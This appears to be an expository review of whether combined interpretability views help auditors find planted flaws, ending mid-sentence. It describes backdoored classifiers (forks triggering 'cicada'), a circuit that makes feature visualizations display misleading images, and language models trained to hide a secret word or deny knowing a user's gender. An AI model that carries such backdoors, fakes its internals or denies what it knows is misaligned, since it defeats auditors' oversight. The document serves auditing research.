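# Do Combined Interpretability Views Help Auditors Find Flaws in AI Models?

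## The views, the planted flaws and what counts as an improvement

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. A single photograph can produce millions of activations, too many for anyone to read, so researchers have devised methods that turn some of them into a picture, map or table, called a view. An auditor, which can be a person, a team or an AI agent, uses views to find flaws in a model.

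Each view covers only one aspect of the network, so many interfaces show several on the same screen. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article, made an early case for doing this. It objected that researchers were studying each technique in isolation, and it presented a series of interfaces that combined them, which it described as speculative. Testing whether such interfaces help auditors find more flaws requires experiments on models with known flaws.

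Most of what follows uses one such model as its example. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, took a standard classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and, as one of twelve faults in a benchmark, trained it to label pictures of forks as cicadas. They used a second network to find photographs that contained a fork, changed the label on about one training picture in 1,500, and trained the classifier further on the altered set. The training only partly worked, because the classifier answered "cicada" for only 30.8% of fork pictures outside the training set. An auditor who tries three fork pictures therefore has about one chance in three of seeing nothing wrong.

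### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of one input by how much it influenced the output. A simple recipe multiplies each input value by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if that value rose slightly:

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot x$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for one category (say, cicada), $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of gradients, and $\odot$ means multiplication item by item. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the cicada score rises at a rate of 3 per unit increase in that value, the pixel gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A pixel gets zero, however bright it is, if changing it slightly does not affect the cicada score.

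Many of the more elaborate methods are close to this one. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start from three popular requirements: the scores must add up to the change in output from a reference input, a feature with no effect must score zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must equal the sum of their scores. They prove that, for smooth models, any method that meets all three gives gradient times input, with the input measured from the reference, plus a remainder that is zero when the model is linear.

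The auditor sees a heatmap over the photograph. Suppose the classifier has labelled a photograph of a set table "cicada". A good heatmap would highlight the fork, which would be a strong clue. But the auditor must already have that photograph. Casper and colleagues make this objection to every method that relies on a dataset, because such methods can only describe how the model handles features the dataset already contains. None of the 1,000 categories is "fork", so the auditor has no folder of fork photographs to try.

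The glow also shows only a location, so the auditor has to guess the concept. It might be the tines, the shine of the metal or the rim of the plate behind. Gradient times input has a known tendency to behave like an edge detector, and a fork is mostly edges, so the map might highlight the fork even if the classifier is sound.

Maps can also miss features that matter. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes how this happens through saturation. Once a feature has pushed part of the network into a flat region, small changes to the feature no longer change the output, so the gradient is zero and the feature gets no score. More generally, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods which are complete and linear (the first and third requirements above) can do no better than random guessing at tasks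 such as identifying a feature the model wrongly relies on. This is a worst-case result, but it does rule out treating a heatmap as proof.

### Feature visualization

An attribution map concerns one photograph, while a feature visualization is an image synthesized to strongly activate one unit of the network, which may be a neuron, a group of neurons or the output for a whole category. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure, which starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. For a category, the article recommends raising the raw score rather than the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of rival categories.

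Without constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained patterns that activate the unit but don't resemble anything recognizable. Researchers therefore constrain it by penalizing fine detail, jittering the image between steps, or restricting the search to images that are plausible under a second, generative model. Stronger constraints make the image more lifelike, but they also make it harder to tell which parts came from the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the same concern, that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the model.

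For the fork classifier, the auditor would synthesize an image for the cicada output. It might show veined wings, segmented bodies and perhaps rows of parallel prongs. A major advantage of the method for this kind of search is that the auditor doesn't need a photograph of a fork. However, optimization tends to produce one extreme example, and this category now covers two unrelated things, so the image may show only the insect. Adding a term to the optimization objective can push a set of images to differ from one another, but it also introduces stray details unrelated to the unit.

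Some units respond to odd mixtures of things even though no one has tampered with them. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in an ordinary image classifier that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. An auditor looking for planted flaws could easily report it. That would be a false lead, a pattern in a view that suggests a flaw the model does not have.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenged the method itself by adding a small circuit to a classifier so that a unit that responds to feathers in photographs produces a doughnut when visualized. A variant of the circuit could make units display the Mona Lisa. Replacing every visualization in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Few auditors will face such sabotage, but Geirhos and colleagues also examined untampered networks and found that synthesized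 images travel through them largely along different paths from natural ones. *Feature Visualization* had argued that optimization separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. That argument is much weaker if the paths differ, and a cicada image without prongs is then only weak evidence that the model lacks the flaw.

### The logit lens

The logit lens reads activations as words, so it needs a language model in place of the fork classifier. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at every position, which token comes next. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer adds an update to a running list of numbers: $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$. After the last layer the model normalizes the list and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A blogger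 who writes as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, to apply that final step early:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if processing stopped at layer $\ell$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that stopping there is the same as setting the updates from all remaining layers to zero.

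The auditor sees a grid. In the *PatchLens* version (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), each row is a position in the text, each column is a layer, and each cell lists the tokens closest to the model's state at that position and layer. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 lists "France" first and "Paris" third.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) provide a counterpart to the fork in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained language models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In the model whose word was "smile", the probability of that token rises sharply at around layers 30 to 37 and drops before the output. An auditor who scans the grid would find "smile" in the later columns, even though the text never contains it.

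The grid cannot show whether the model uses what appears there. Lincroft and colleagues note that a later layer may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. The method also assumes, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, that an intermediate state has the format the output step expects, but sometimes it does not. Belrose and colleagues found that for two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top entry in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a small correction for each layer and applies it before the final step. Neither version has a good way to display an idea that takes more than one token to express.

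### Clustering views

A clustering view groups inputs that the model treats as similar. The auditor runs a batch of inputs through the model, records one layer's activations for each, and uses an algorithm to sort them into groups or flatten them into a map where similar inputs lie close together.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, designed a version for a problem almost identical to the fork problem. They reasoned that two pictures can receive the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should appear in the activations. They took all the training pictures with one label, recorded the last hidden layer's activations, reduced the number of dimensions and split the pictures into two groups. In one test, they had added a sticky note to images of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits.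 The method split the "speed limit" class into genuine speed limit signs and stop signs with notes on them.

Grouping everything labelled "cicada" in the same way might put insects in one group and dinner tables in the other, and thumbnails would make the problem obvious. This works only if the batch includes pictures of forks, which is also true of attribution maps. The thumbnails would not show whether the model reacts to the forks or to the plates and food that usually appear with them.

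The bigger problem is that the algorithm Chen and colleagues preferred always returns two groups, whether or not there are two kinds of picture. They suggest several checks, and the quickest is to compare the groups' sizes, since clean classes tended to split about evenly and poisoned ones did not. That check would have trouble with the fork example. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the classifier, has about 1.28 million training pictures, so one in 1,500 is roughly 850 forks, beside at most 1,300 real cicadas. The groups would then split about 40 to 60, which is close to how a clean class splits.

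The popular method t-SNE makes flat maps by placing points on a plane so that near neighbours in the data stay near neighbours in the picture. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could equally have come from data with almost no clusters. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data leaves the plot unchanged, and a large enough constant makes all the points in the data nearly the same distance apart. In their experiments, points that lay far from all the others also often disappeared into the main groups, and a few forks in a large batch of insects could disappear the same way. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that practitioners commonly read meaning into the distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those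 distances.

Some clustering views group attribution maps instead of activations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) computes a heatmap for every picture, shrinks them all to one size and clusters them, so that heatmaps showing the same shortcut form a group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes that individual heatmaps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids a shortcut, and the clustering is meant to fill that gap. The result counts as one view because the auditor looks at a single display, even though one method feeds the other.

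### Why researchers plant flaws

When an auditor reports a flaw in an ordinary model, nobody can check whether the report is correct or count the flaws the auditor missed. Casper and colleagues planted flaws so that they could do both.

The fork is the trigger for a trojan, a flaw that makes a model give a specific wrong output when a specific trigger appears in the input. In other trojans, the trigger is something an attacker adds, like the sticky note on the stop sign. Casper and colleagues think triggers that occur naturally in photographs may be the most realistic kind.

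A spurious correlation is subtler, because the training labels can all be correct. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses handwritten digits in which half the zeros are red and all the remaining digits are white. A model that learns to treat red digits as zeros does well on this data but misclassifies a red seven.

In language models, the planted flaw is often a hidden behaviour. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of models with such behaviours, built by the group behind the "smile" model as a follow-up. One keeps a word secret. Another follows encoded instructions but will not disclose them. A third answers as though it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it.

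Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues concede that training tends to implant trojans strongly, so success on a benchmark may overstate success in real debugging. Cywiński and colleagues add that training on a small, narrow set of examples can leave artificial traces in the activations, which make methods that examine a model's internals unrealistically effective. They mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat to counter this. Such traces would also bias comparisons between displays, because they would make a clustering view or a logit lens look more effective without helping an auditor who only talks to the model.

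### Side by side, or linked

Juxtaposition means placing views next to each other. Multiple coordinated views are separate displays linked so that selecting an item in one highlights it in the others. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has many examples of linking. For example, when the reader hovers over the icon for a detector in the network, a heatmap on the photograph shows where that detector fired, and a legend updates to show which categories it supports.

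If the cluster map and attribution maps for the fork classifier are simply juxtaposed, or placed side by side, an auditor must notice an odd island on the cluster map, work out which photographs it contains, find their heatmaps and remember all this while comparing them. In a coordinated display, clicking the island would bring up those heatmaps. The auditor would have the same information but less to hold in working memory (a lower cognitive load), so a poor result for juxtaposed views would not prove that coordinated views don't help.

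### Four conditions for a fair comparison

A combination counts as an improvement only if it beats the best single view, meaning the view that does best alone on the same task. Suppose auditors find 20% of planted flaws with no view, 30% with attribution maps, 60% with a clustering view and 55% with both. The combination almost triples their success compared with having no view, but they would find more flaws with clustering alone and wouldn't have to learn a second tool. The comparison is also relevant to complementarity, the degree to which one view reveals flaws that another misses. If attribution maps catch only flaws that clustering also catches, adding them to clustering can't help. Ideally, the experimenters pick the best single view using a separate set of models, because a view picked from the same results may have done best partly by luck.

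A group with no view is still useful for checking whether the task needs views. In the first secret-word experiment, the logit lens's top guess was right at least once in ten tries for 35% of the models, compared with 95% for a second language model that read only the hints.

Auditors also need the same total time for the audit, however many views they use. Four displays take longer to read than one, and anyone who spends longer with a model is likely to find more in it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that understanding the many detectors with a slight influence on a single output would take "hours of human auditing". If only the group with the combined views gets those extra hours, the experiment can't separate the effect of the views from the effect of the time. AI agents should get equal budgets of tool calls or computation. Practice should come before timing starts,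 because the combined views need longer instructions and learning them would otherwise reduce that group's audit time.

Some of the models must be clean. If every model in a study has a flaw, an auditor who always reports a flaw is always right, and a display that merely raises suspicion appears to help. The four views can easily make sound models look suspicious. Two groups appear in any class, a unit may respond to both cats and cars, and a heatmap may trace every edge. If each of the four views produced a false lead on one clean model in ten, independently of the others, an auditor with all four would meet at least one false lead on 34% of clean models ($1 - 0.9^4$). Combining views can therefore reveal more real flaws and still make the auditor's reports less trustworthy.

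Finally, the score should depend on whether the auditor names the flaw, not on how confident or satisfied the auditor feels, because how people feel about a tool can differ from how well they do with it. Lincroft and colleagues gave 61 people without a machine-learning background either PatchLens or an established teaching tool. The PatchLens group reported lower mental demand, but the test of what people had learned was inconclusive. If the study had measured only how the tool felt to use, PatchLens would have appeared better. Lincroft and colleagues also cite research in which practitioners trusted attribution-style tools more than the methods warranted, so high confidence may even be a warning sign.

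Naming the flaw also needs a strict definition. "It has trouble with kitchens" is a weaker finding than "forks make it answer cicada", and a marking scheme has to set the credit for each in advance. The number of guesses allowed matters just as much. When Cywiński and colleagues took five candidate words from the logit lens instead of one, its success rate on the secret-word models rose from 35% to 75%. Their later test on the user's gender had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

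## What theory predicts about adding views

Interpretability researchers usually argue for combining views by saying that each method supplies something the others lack. Psychologists and interface designers have long warned that every extra display takes time and attention. Together, the two arguments suggest when a combination should beat the best single view and when it should do worse.

### How the views might fit together

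In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Chris Olah and colleagues argue that different methods provide different information about the same network. Feature visualization shows what a unit detects, but not whether the unit affected the network's decision. Attribution estimates that effect, but inside the network it scores items like "neuron 538", which mean nothing even to an expert. With a feature visualization beside each attribution score, the reader can see, for example, that a floppy-ear detector raised the network's score for "Labrador retriever". A grouping method then keeps the display small enough to read.

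One of their interfaces explains why a classifier might label a photograph of a puppy and a kitten as a Labrador retriever or a tiger cat. The classifier, GoogLeNet, runs the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. The interface represents each channel in one middle layer with an icon made by feature visualization. It estimates each channel's contribution to the two answers by applying the gradient-times-input recipe to channels instead of pixels, then uses these estimates to filter the icons. Hovering over an icon shows a heatmap of where that channel fired.

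Suppose an auditor used this interface on a photograph of a set table that the fork classifier had labelled "cicada". The icon with the largest contribution to "cicada" might show rows of prongs, and its heatmap would cover the fork. Unlike an ordinary heatmap, the interface would show both the location and the concept, but the auditor would still need a photograph with a fork in it.

Grouping neurons gives the reader fewer things to inspect. A layer can contain tens of thousands of neurons, counting each channel at each position separately. Olah and colleagues arrange the activations in a table $A$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximate it as the product of two much smaller tables, $A \approx WH$. The reader then sees a handful of groups, each with a map of positions (a column of $W$) and a mixture of channels (a row of $H$).

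Grouping loses some detail, so the designer has to choose what to preserve. The groups can reproduce the activations as closely as possible, which favours what the network detected, or the attributions, which favours what produced the answer. On a crowded table, plates and food might cause most of the activity, so groups built from activations could hide a weak fork detector that has a large effect on the cicada score. The groups also differ between photographs, so an auditor can't learn one set and look for it in every image.

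In this interface the views form a chain, so the auditor gets a usable clue only if attribution ranks the right channel near the top and that channel's icon is readable. If each happens 70% of the time, independently, the auditor gets a clue 49% of the time. That is a large improvement if neither view alone would have been enough to name the fork. But each view added to the chain lowers the figure, and if one view wrongly filters out a channel, the auditor misses evidence that the other would have shown. If either view could reveal the flaw by itself, two independent views with a 70% chance each would succeed 91% of the time, provided the auditor had time to read both properly.

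Olah and colleagues offer worked examples as evidence that their interfaces are useful. They report no test with users and no search for known flaws, and they chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. The examples show that such displays can be built and can provide a plausible explanation of how the model processes a picture, but not that the explanation is correct or that a reader would find a fault sooner. They also discuss some of the risks, including unreliable attribution methods and readers drawing wrong conclusions from accurate displays.

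Many engineering advances have come from combining known techniques. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent called Rainbow outperformed earlier agents in 2017 by combining existing improvements. Interpretability views differ from Rainbow's components in that they only help if an auditor takes the time to read them.

### Dividing a fixed amount of time

An auditor with unlimited time and perfect judgement could never do worse with an extra view, because they would ignore it if it was useless. Any harm from adding a view must therefore come from limited time, limited attention or mistakes in reading the views.

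A small model shows how much time alone can matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an auditor who spends time $t$ with a view finds a flaw with probability

$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

where $r$ is a rate that depends on the view and the flaw. At a rate of 1, the first unit of time gives a 63% chance of success and the next adds only 23 percentage points, because most of what the auditor can find with that view comes early.

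Now suppose a model has either a trojan or a spurious correlation, with equal probability. One view has a rate of 1 for trojans and 0.1 for spurious correlations, and the other view has the opposite rates. The auditor has two units of time. An auditor who spends both on one view finds 86% of the flaws for which its rate is 1 and 18% of the others, or 52% on average. An auditor who spends one unit on each view finds $1 - e^{-(1 + 0.1)}$, or 67%, of each kind of flaw.

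With these symmetrical rates, splitting the time between the two views never raises the average chance of missing a flaw, provided that switching takes no time. The chance of missing a flaw after splitting is the geometric mean of the chances of missing it with each view alone (here 14% and 82%), and a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average.

However, switching usually takes extra time, because the auditor has to find the matching item in the other display and remember what the question was. If this takes up about a third of the total time, the gain disappears.

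| Situation in the illustrative model | One view throughout | Time split between two views |
|---|---|---|
| Each view is strong on a different flaw (rates 1 and 0.1) | 52% | 67% |
| The same, with a third of the time lost to switching | 52% | 52% |
| The views overlap more (rates 1 and 0.5) | 75% | 78% |
| One view is stronger on both flaws (rate 1 against 0.1) | 86% | 67% |

When the views overlap more, the gain is so small that losing 8% of the time to switching cancels it. When one view is stronger on every flaw, adding the weaker one lowers success by 19 points, even though the auditor can still see the stronger one. An auditor who knew which view was stronger would ignore the other, but auditors of real models rarely know what kind of flaw they are looking for.

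The benefit of combining views also depends on the length of the audit. With a tenth of the time, auditors would find 10.1% of flaws using the specialized views in the top row separately and 10.4% using them together, a difference that almost no experiment could detect. A short laboratory session could therefore miss a benefit that would appear in a long audit.

The model treats the views as separate searches, so it leaves out the main argument of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. If an icon makes an attribution score readable, the auditor's rate with both views together is higher than the sum of the rates with each view alone, and the table understates the benefit of combining them. How often that happens has to be measured.

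### False leads add up too

If an auditor uses four views that err independently, and each gives a false lead on 10% of clean models, the auditor has a 34% chance of getting at least one false lead on a clean model. Halving each view's rate to 5% would cut that chance to 19%. This is close to the worst case at that rate, which is 20% and occurs if no two views ever mislead on the same model. The chance would fall to 5% if all four views misled on the same models.

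One remedy is to report a flaw only when at least two of the four views point to one. That would cut the rate of false reports to 1.4%, well below the 5% for a single view. But this rule works badly with complementary views, which are good at finding different flaws and so rarely reveal the same one. In the top row of the table, the chance that both views reveal the same flaw is about 6% (63% times 10%), compared with 67% for at least one of them. The rule also gives less protection against false reports when views err for the same reason. For example, two attribution maps that both behave like edge detectors would both highlight the outline of a fork, even if the classifier were sound.

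Auditors would often do better to check a suspicion on the model itself. An auditor who suspects that forks trigger a trojan could collect 20 new pictures of forks and run the classifier on them. The planted trojan works on only 30.8% of fork pictures, but if the results are independent, the chance that it would fail on all 20 is less than one in a thousand. The views then only have to produce good suspicions, though every false lead still takes time to test.

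### The load on working memory

Cognitive load theory describes how the limits of working memory affect learning and problem solving. In *Story of a Research Program*, the educational psychologist John Sweller traces the theory to an experiment with number puzzles. Students were allowed two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29, and could solve each puzzle only by alternating them. They solved almost all the puzzles, but very few noticed the rule.

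The theory attributes this to the small capacity of working memory. Students who keep comparing the current number with the target and working out which move would bring them closer have little capacity left to notice a pattern. The load on working memory can be intrinsic, meaning it comes from the difficulty of the material, or extraneous, meaning it comes from how the material is presented. A designer can reduce extraneous load.

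Similarly, an auditor could open each odd photograph, read its heatmap and look up its cluster without error, yet never notice that all of these photographs contain a fork.

Two effects from research on teaching are relevant to the design of multiple views. The first, the split-attention effect, is that people learn less when they have to combine information from separate places. In 1988, Tarmizi and Sweller studied why worked examples, which helped students in other parts of mathematics, failed to help in geometry. The usual format separates the diagram from the steps of the solution, so a student who reads a statement about an angle has to remember it while searching the diagram. When the researchers wrote the steps onto the diagram, students learned more from the examples than from solving problems themselves. In 1991, Chandler and Sweller compared the two formats over three months of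 industrial training, using electrical material that trainees could understand only by combining text and diagram. Trainees given the integrated format did better throughout.

Juxtaposed views are much like the separated format. Linking them removes the need to search from panel to panel, so cognitive load theory predicts that linked views will work better than the same views placed side by side without links.

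The redundancy effect is that information people don't need can hinder their learning. In another of their 1991 experiments, Chandler and Sweller used a diagram of blood flowing through the heart, lungs and body, with text that repeated what the diagram showed. Students who had only the diagram learned more than students who had both, even when the text was integrated into the diagram. Integration therefore helps when neither part can be understood alone, but when one part is enough, it is better to remove the other.

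A display with two similar attribution maps may well produce this effect, since the auditor has to read the second map to discover that it adds almost nothing. But an auditor has reason to doubt each view, while a student can assume that the diagram in a lesson is correct. Agreement between two views is useful evidence if they tend to fail for different reasons, so some repetition may be worth the extra reading.

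The evidence for the split-attention effect is mixed. Two meta-analyses of teaching experiments support it, and the earlier one, by Ginns in 2006, put the average advantage of integrated material at 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. But *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?* (2024) notes that several recent studies failed to replicate the effect. Its own experiment assigned 146 university students to separated or integrated material in a large or small format. Integration made no difference to what they remembered or understood, or to how much unnecessary mental load they reported.

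The split-attention effect is better supported than the explanation for it. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, examined whether separated material imposes more extraneous load, and most of the studies that had measured load could not confirm that it does. Questionnaires may be poor at measuring load. These experiments also measured learning from prepared lessons, which is a different task from searching for an unknown fault.

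The theory sometimes favours more displays. Comparing two visible pictures by moving the eyes is easier than comparing a visible picture with a remembered one, and people may hold only one complex object in visual working memory while they look back and forth. If an auditor needs both a cluster map and a heatmap, showing them together should therefore impose less load than showing one after the other. But an unnecessary view takes up attention without reducing what the auditor has to remember.

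### Eight rules for multiple views

Interface designers had weighed these costs well before anyone built multi-view displays for neural networks. In 2000, Wang Baldonado, Woodruff and Kuchinsky published eight rules for systems that use several views to investigate one thing. They based the rules on a workshop and their own experience building such systems, so the rules reflect expert judgement rather than experimental findings. Scherr's *Multiple and Coordinated Views in Information Visualization* and a presentation by Kong (2004) describe each rule and its main benefits and costs.

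| Rule | Advice | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Use several views when the data, the users or the levels of detail are varied | Less to remember | Learning, computing, screen space |
| Complementarity | Use several views when they bring out relationships or differences | Less remembering, comparing and switching | Learning, computing, screen space |
| Decomposition | Break complex data into manageable parts | Less remembering and comparing | Learning, computing, screen space |
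| Parsimony | Use as few views as possible | Less learning, computing and screen space | More remembering, comparing and switching |
| Space and time | Weigh what presenting the views costs against what they offer | Less computing and screen space | More remembering and comparing |
| Self-evidence | Make relationships between views visible, for example by highlighting | Easier learning and comparing | Computing |
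| Consistency | Keep the controls and the state of the views consistent | Easier learning and comparing | Computing |
| Attention management | Direct the user to the right view at the right time | Less remembering and switching | Computing |

The top four rules help a designer decide whether to add a view, but they conflict. For the fork classifier, complementarity would justify an attribution map, a feature visualization and a cluster map, because each shows something different, while parsimony would count against all three. Following either rule means giving up the benefits of the other, and the rules provide no way to determine how much screen space or learning time a given saving in memory is worth.

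Suppose the illustrative model has four equally likely types of flaw and four views. Each view has a rate of 1 for its own type and 0.1 for the rest, and each view after the first wastes 10% of the auditor's two units of time. Success rises from 35% with one view to 40% with two, then falls to 39% with three and 37% with four. The numbers are arbitrary, but it is plausible that the best number of views can be smaller than the number available, even when each view specialises in a different type of flaw.

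The last four rules concern presentation and favour linked displays. Placement may also help. Shaikh, Koop and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Systematic Design Considerations of Organizing Multiple Views*, reviewed 360 images of multi-view designs and argue that designers pay too little attention to how the contents of different views relate. They recommend keeping related views close together because information is harder to connect across a wide gap.

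Following the rules doesn't guarantee that a display works. Kong applied them to WEAVE, a system that links a three-dimensional picture of the heart to a histogram and a scatterplot of measurements. He judged it "a quite good multiple view application" but criticized the lack of any user study. He also objected that each example given for the rules was evaluated against only one or two of them, which leaves open what happens when the rules conflict.

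### Measuring what a second view adds

The rule of complementarity gives designers no way to measure how complementary two views are. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for explanations of AI predictions in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. They are mainly concerned that people read more into an explanation than it contains, and they want to pair each explanation with another that corrects the likely mistake.

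Their example is a model that predicts heart attack risk. An attribution might show that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's score, and the patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a small input change that would alter the prediction, might suggest lowering blood pressure and exercising more. On its own, it could imply that blood pressure and exercise are the most important factors. Each explanation corrects the false impression that the other might leave.

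Xuan and colleagues define the information gain from adding explanation $Y$ to explanation $X$ as

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount the two explanations share. To take invented figures, suppose an auditor already has one heatmap. A second heatmap worth 5 units, of which 4.5 repeat the first, adds 0.5. A cluster map worth 4 units, with an overlap of 1, adds 3.

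They aim for partial overlap between explanations rather than the largest possible gain, because people struggle to connect explanations that have nothing in common. They consider a counterfactual and a set of decision rules too repetitive, since both describe which input values determine the output. They think a counterfactual and a ranking of features across the whole dataset overlap too little, while a counterfactual and an attribution for the same prediction have about the right overlap.

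The formula is hard to apply as it stands. Its symbols have exact definitions in information theory, based on probabilities, but Xuan and colleagues suggest estimating $H$ from features such as the length of an explanation and the number of new concepts in it. They don't calculate a value for any pair. Length is an especially doubtful guide for pictures, and two displays can differ in almost every pixel yet lead an auditor to the same conclusion.

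A more serious problem for auditing is that the formula counts information about the model's behaviour in general. A view could add a great deal of that and nothing about the flaw. If $F$ stands for which flaw the model has, the relevant quantity in standard information theory is

$$I(F;Y \mid X) = H(F \mid X) - H(F \mid X, Y)$$

which is the amount by which $Y$ reduces uncertainty about the flaw once the auditor has seen $X$. Here $H$ has its standard meaning of uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose four flaws are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and a heatmap narrows them to two, leaving 1 bit. A cluster map that distinguishes between the remaining two is worth 1 bit. A second heatmap that only separates the same pairs again is worth nothing, however rich it looks.

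Experimenters can measure this quantity, at least roughly, by planting flaws, because they then know $F$ and can count the flaws that auditors miss with one view but find with another. The quantity can never be negative, because it describes an ideal auditor, who loses nothing by having more information. A real auditor may extract much less information than the views provide.

Xuan and colleagues leave user studies to future work, in which they plan to test whether a complementary pair of explanations prevents more misconceptions than a plain warning about what each one omits. They acknowledge that complicated pairs could damage trust and increase cognitive load. They also do not test what happens if people settle on the first explanation they see and use the second only to confirm it.

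### Predictions that experiments can decide

Experimenters could separate the effect of information from the effect of attention by adding a near-copy of a view auditors already have, such as a second attribution map made by a similar method. If only information matters, auditors should find the same number of flaws, whereas the redundancy effect predicts that they will find fewer.

Comparing linked views with the same views unlinked would test how much memory matters, because any advantage of linking must come from easier searching and comparing. If linked views do no better, the effort of matching items across panels probably isn't what limits auditors.

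The choice of flaws should matter as much as the choice of display. If each view is best for different flaws, a combination should beat the best single view on a mixed set, and its lead should grow as auditors get more time, until they find nearly all the flaws. If one view is best for every flaw, the combination should do worse than that view alone, and practice should narrow the gap as auditors learn which display to ignore. An experiment with only one type of flaw can't distinguish a bad combination from a good one tested on the wrong type, so studies need to report results for each type separately.

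Auditors with more views of a clean model will report more flaws that don't exist if false leads accumulate, but fewer if Xuan and colleagues are right that a well-chosen view corrects misreadings of another.

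## Experiments with linked displays of ordinary data

Visualization researchers have tested some of these predictions by having people look up facts in census tables, lists of cars and invented exam marks. These experiments are easier to run than an audit of a neural network because every display is accurate and every question has a known answer.

### Linking two views

In *Snap-together visualization*, North and Shneiderman (2000) tested whether people benefit from a second view itself or from the link between the views. They gave 18 students and staff three versions of a browser for statistics on 45 US states. One version had only a long scrolling report, with the states in alphabetical order. Another added a list of state names beside the report, but clicking on a name did nothing. In the linked version, clicking on a name scrolled the report to that state. Each participant used all three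 versions, in varying order, to answer nine kinds of question.

The unlinked list helped when it contained the answer, as with "how many states in the list begin with the letter M?" Linking made no detectable difference on these questions. Five other kinds of question needed figures from the report, such as the population of Georgia or the state with the highest share of college graduates. On these, people with the unlinked list were no faster than people with the report alone, and North and Shneiderman noticed that they tended to ignore the list. Linking the two panes made people significantly faster on all five. Compared with the report alone, the linked version cut times by about 80% on easy questions and by about half on hard ones.

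The result fits the prediction that linked views work better than the same views placed side by side. But most of the time saved probably came from replacing careful scrolling with a click, which has little to do with memory. People saved the least time, about a third, when comparing two states, the question on which they spent the largest share of their time thinking. Audits also involve a lot of thinking, so an 80% saving is unlikely there.

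North and Shneiderman timed people until they reached the correct answer, so their results can't show whether linking prevents mistakes. They observed that participants were more willing to recheck an answer when it took only a click. They also stated that they were not comparing the linked display with the best alternative.

In two papers from 2003, Ryu and colleagues and Convertino and colleagues had participants answer four questions using two of three views: a map, a scatterplot and a parallel coordinates plot, which draws each item as a line crossing a row of vertical axes, one for each variable. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *An Empirical Study on the Relationship Between the Number of Coordinated Views* that people searched faster and more accurately with the parallel coordinates plot and scatterplot together. They also cite Convertino and colleagues as evidence that switching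 between views takes mental effort, although other researchers have cited the same paper as evidence that switching takes little time. In *Cueing effects of colour on attention management in multiple-view visualisations*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2022) tested whether colour cues could reduce the mental effort of switching.

### When memory runs out

Plumlee and Ware (2006), in *Zooming Versus Multiple Window Interfaces*, worked out when extra windows are worth opening so that people can see two patterns at once instead of remembering one. Participants saw a large map with seven small groups of coloured shapes scattered across it and had to find the one that matched a sample. The groups were too far apart to read at the same time, so people could either zoom in and out or open two windows, keeping one on the sample while moving the other from group to group.

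Plumlee and Ware predicted the time for each method with a simple model:

$$T = S + V(B + D)$$

Here $S$ is the time needed to set up, $V$ is the number of visits to a group, $B$ is the time taken to get there, and $D$ is the time spent looking. They estimated that a move between groups takes about 5.2 seconds by zooming but only 0.1 seconds by eye movement, while each window takes ten seconds to set up. People who can remember only about three simple objects need more visits as the groups get bigger. With $n$ shapes in each group, the estimates in seconds were

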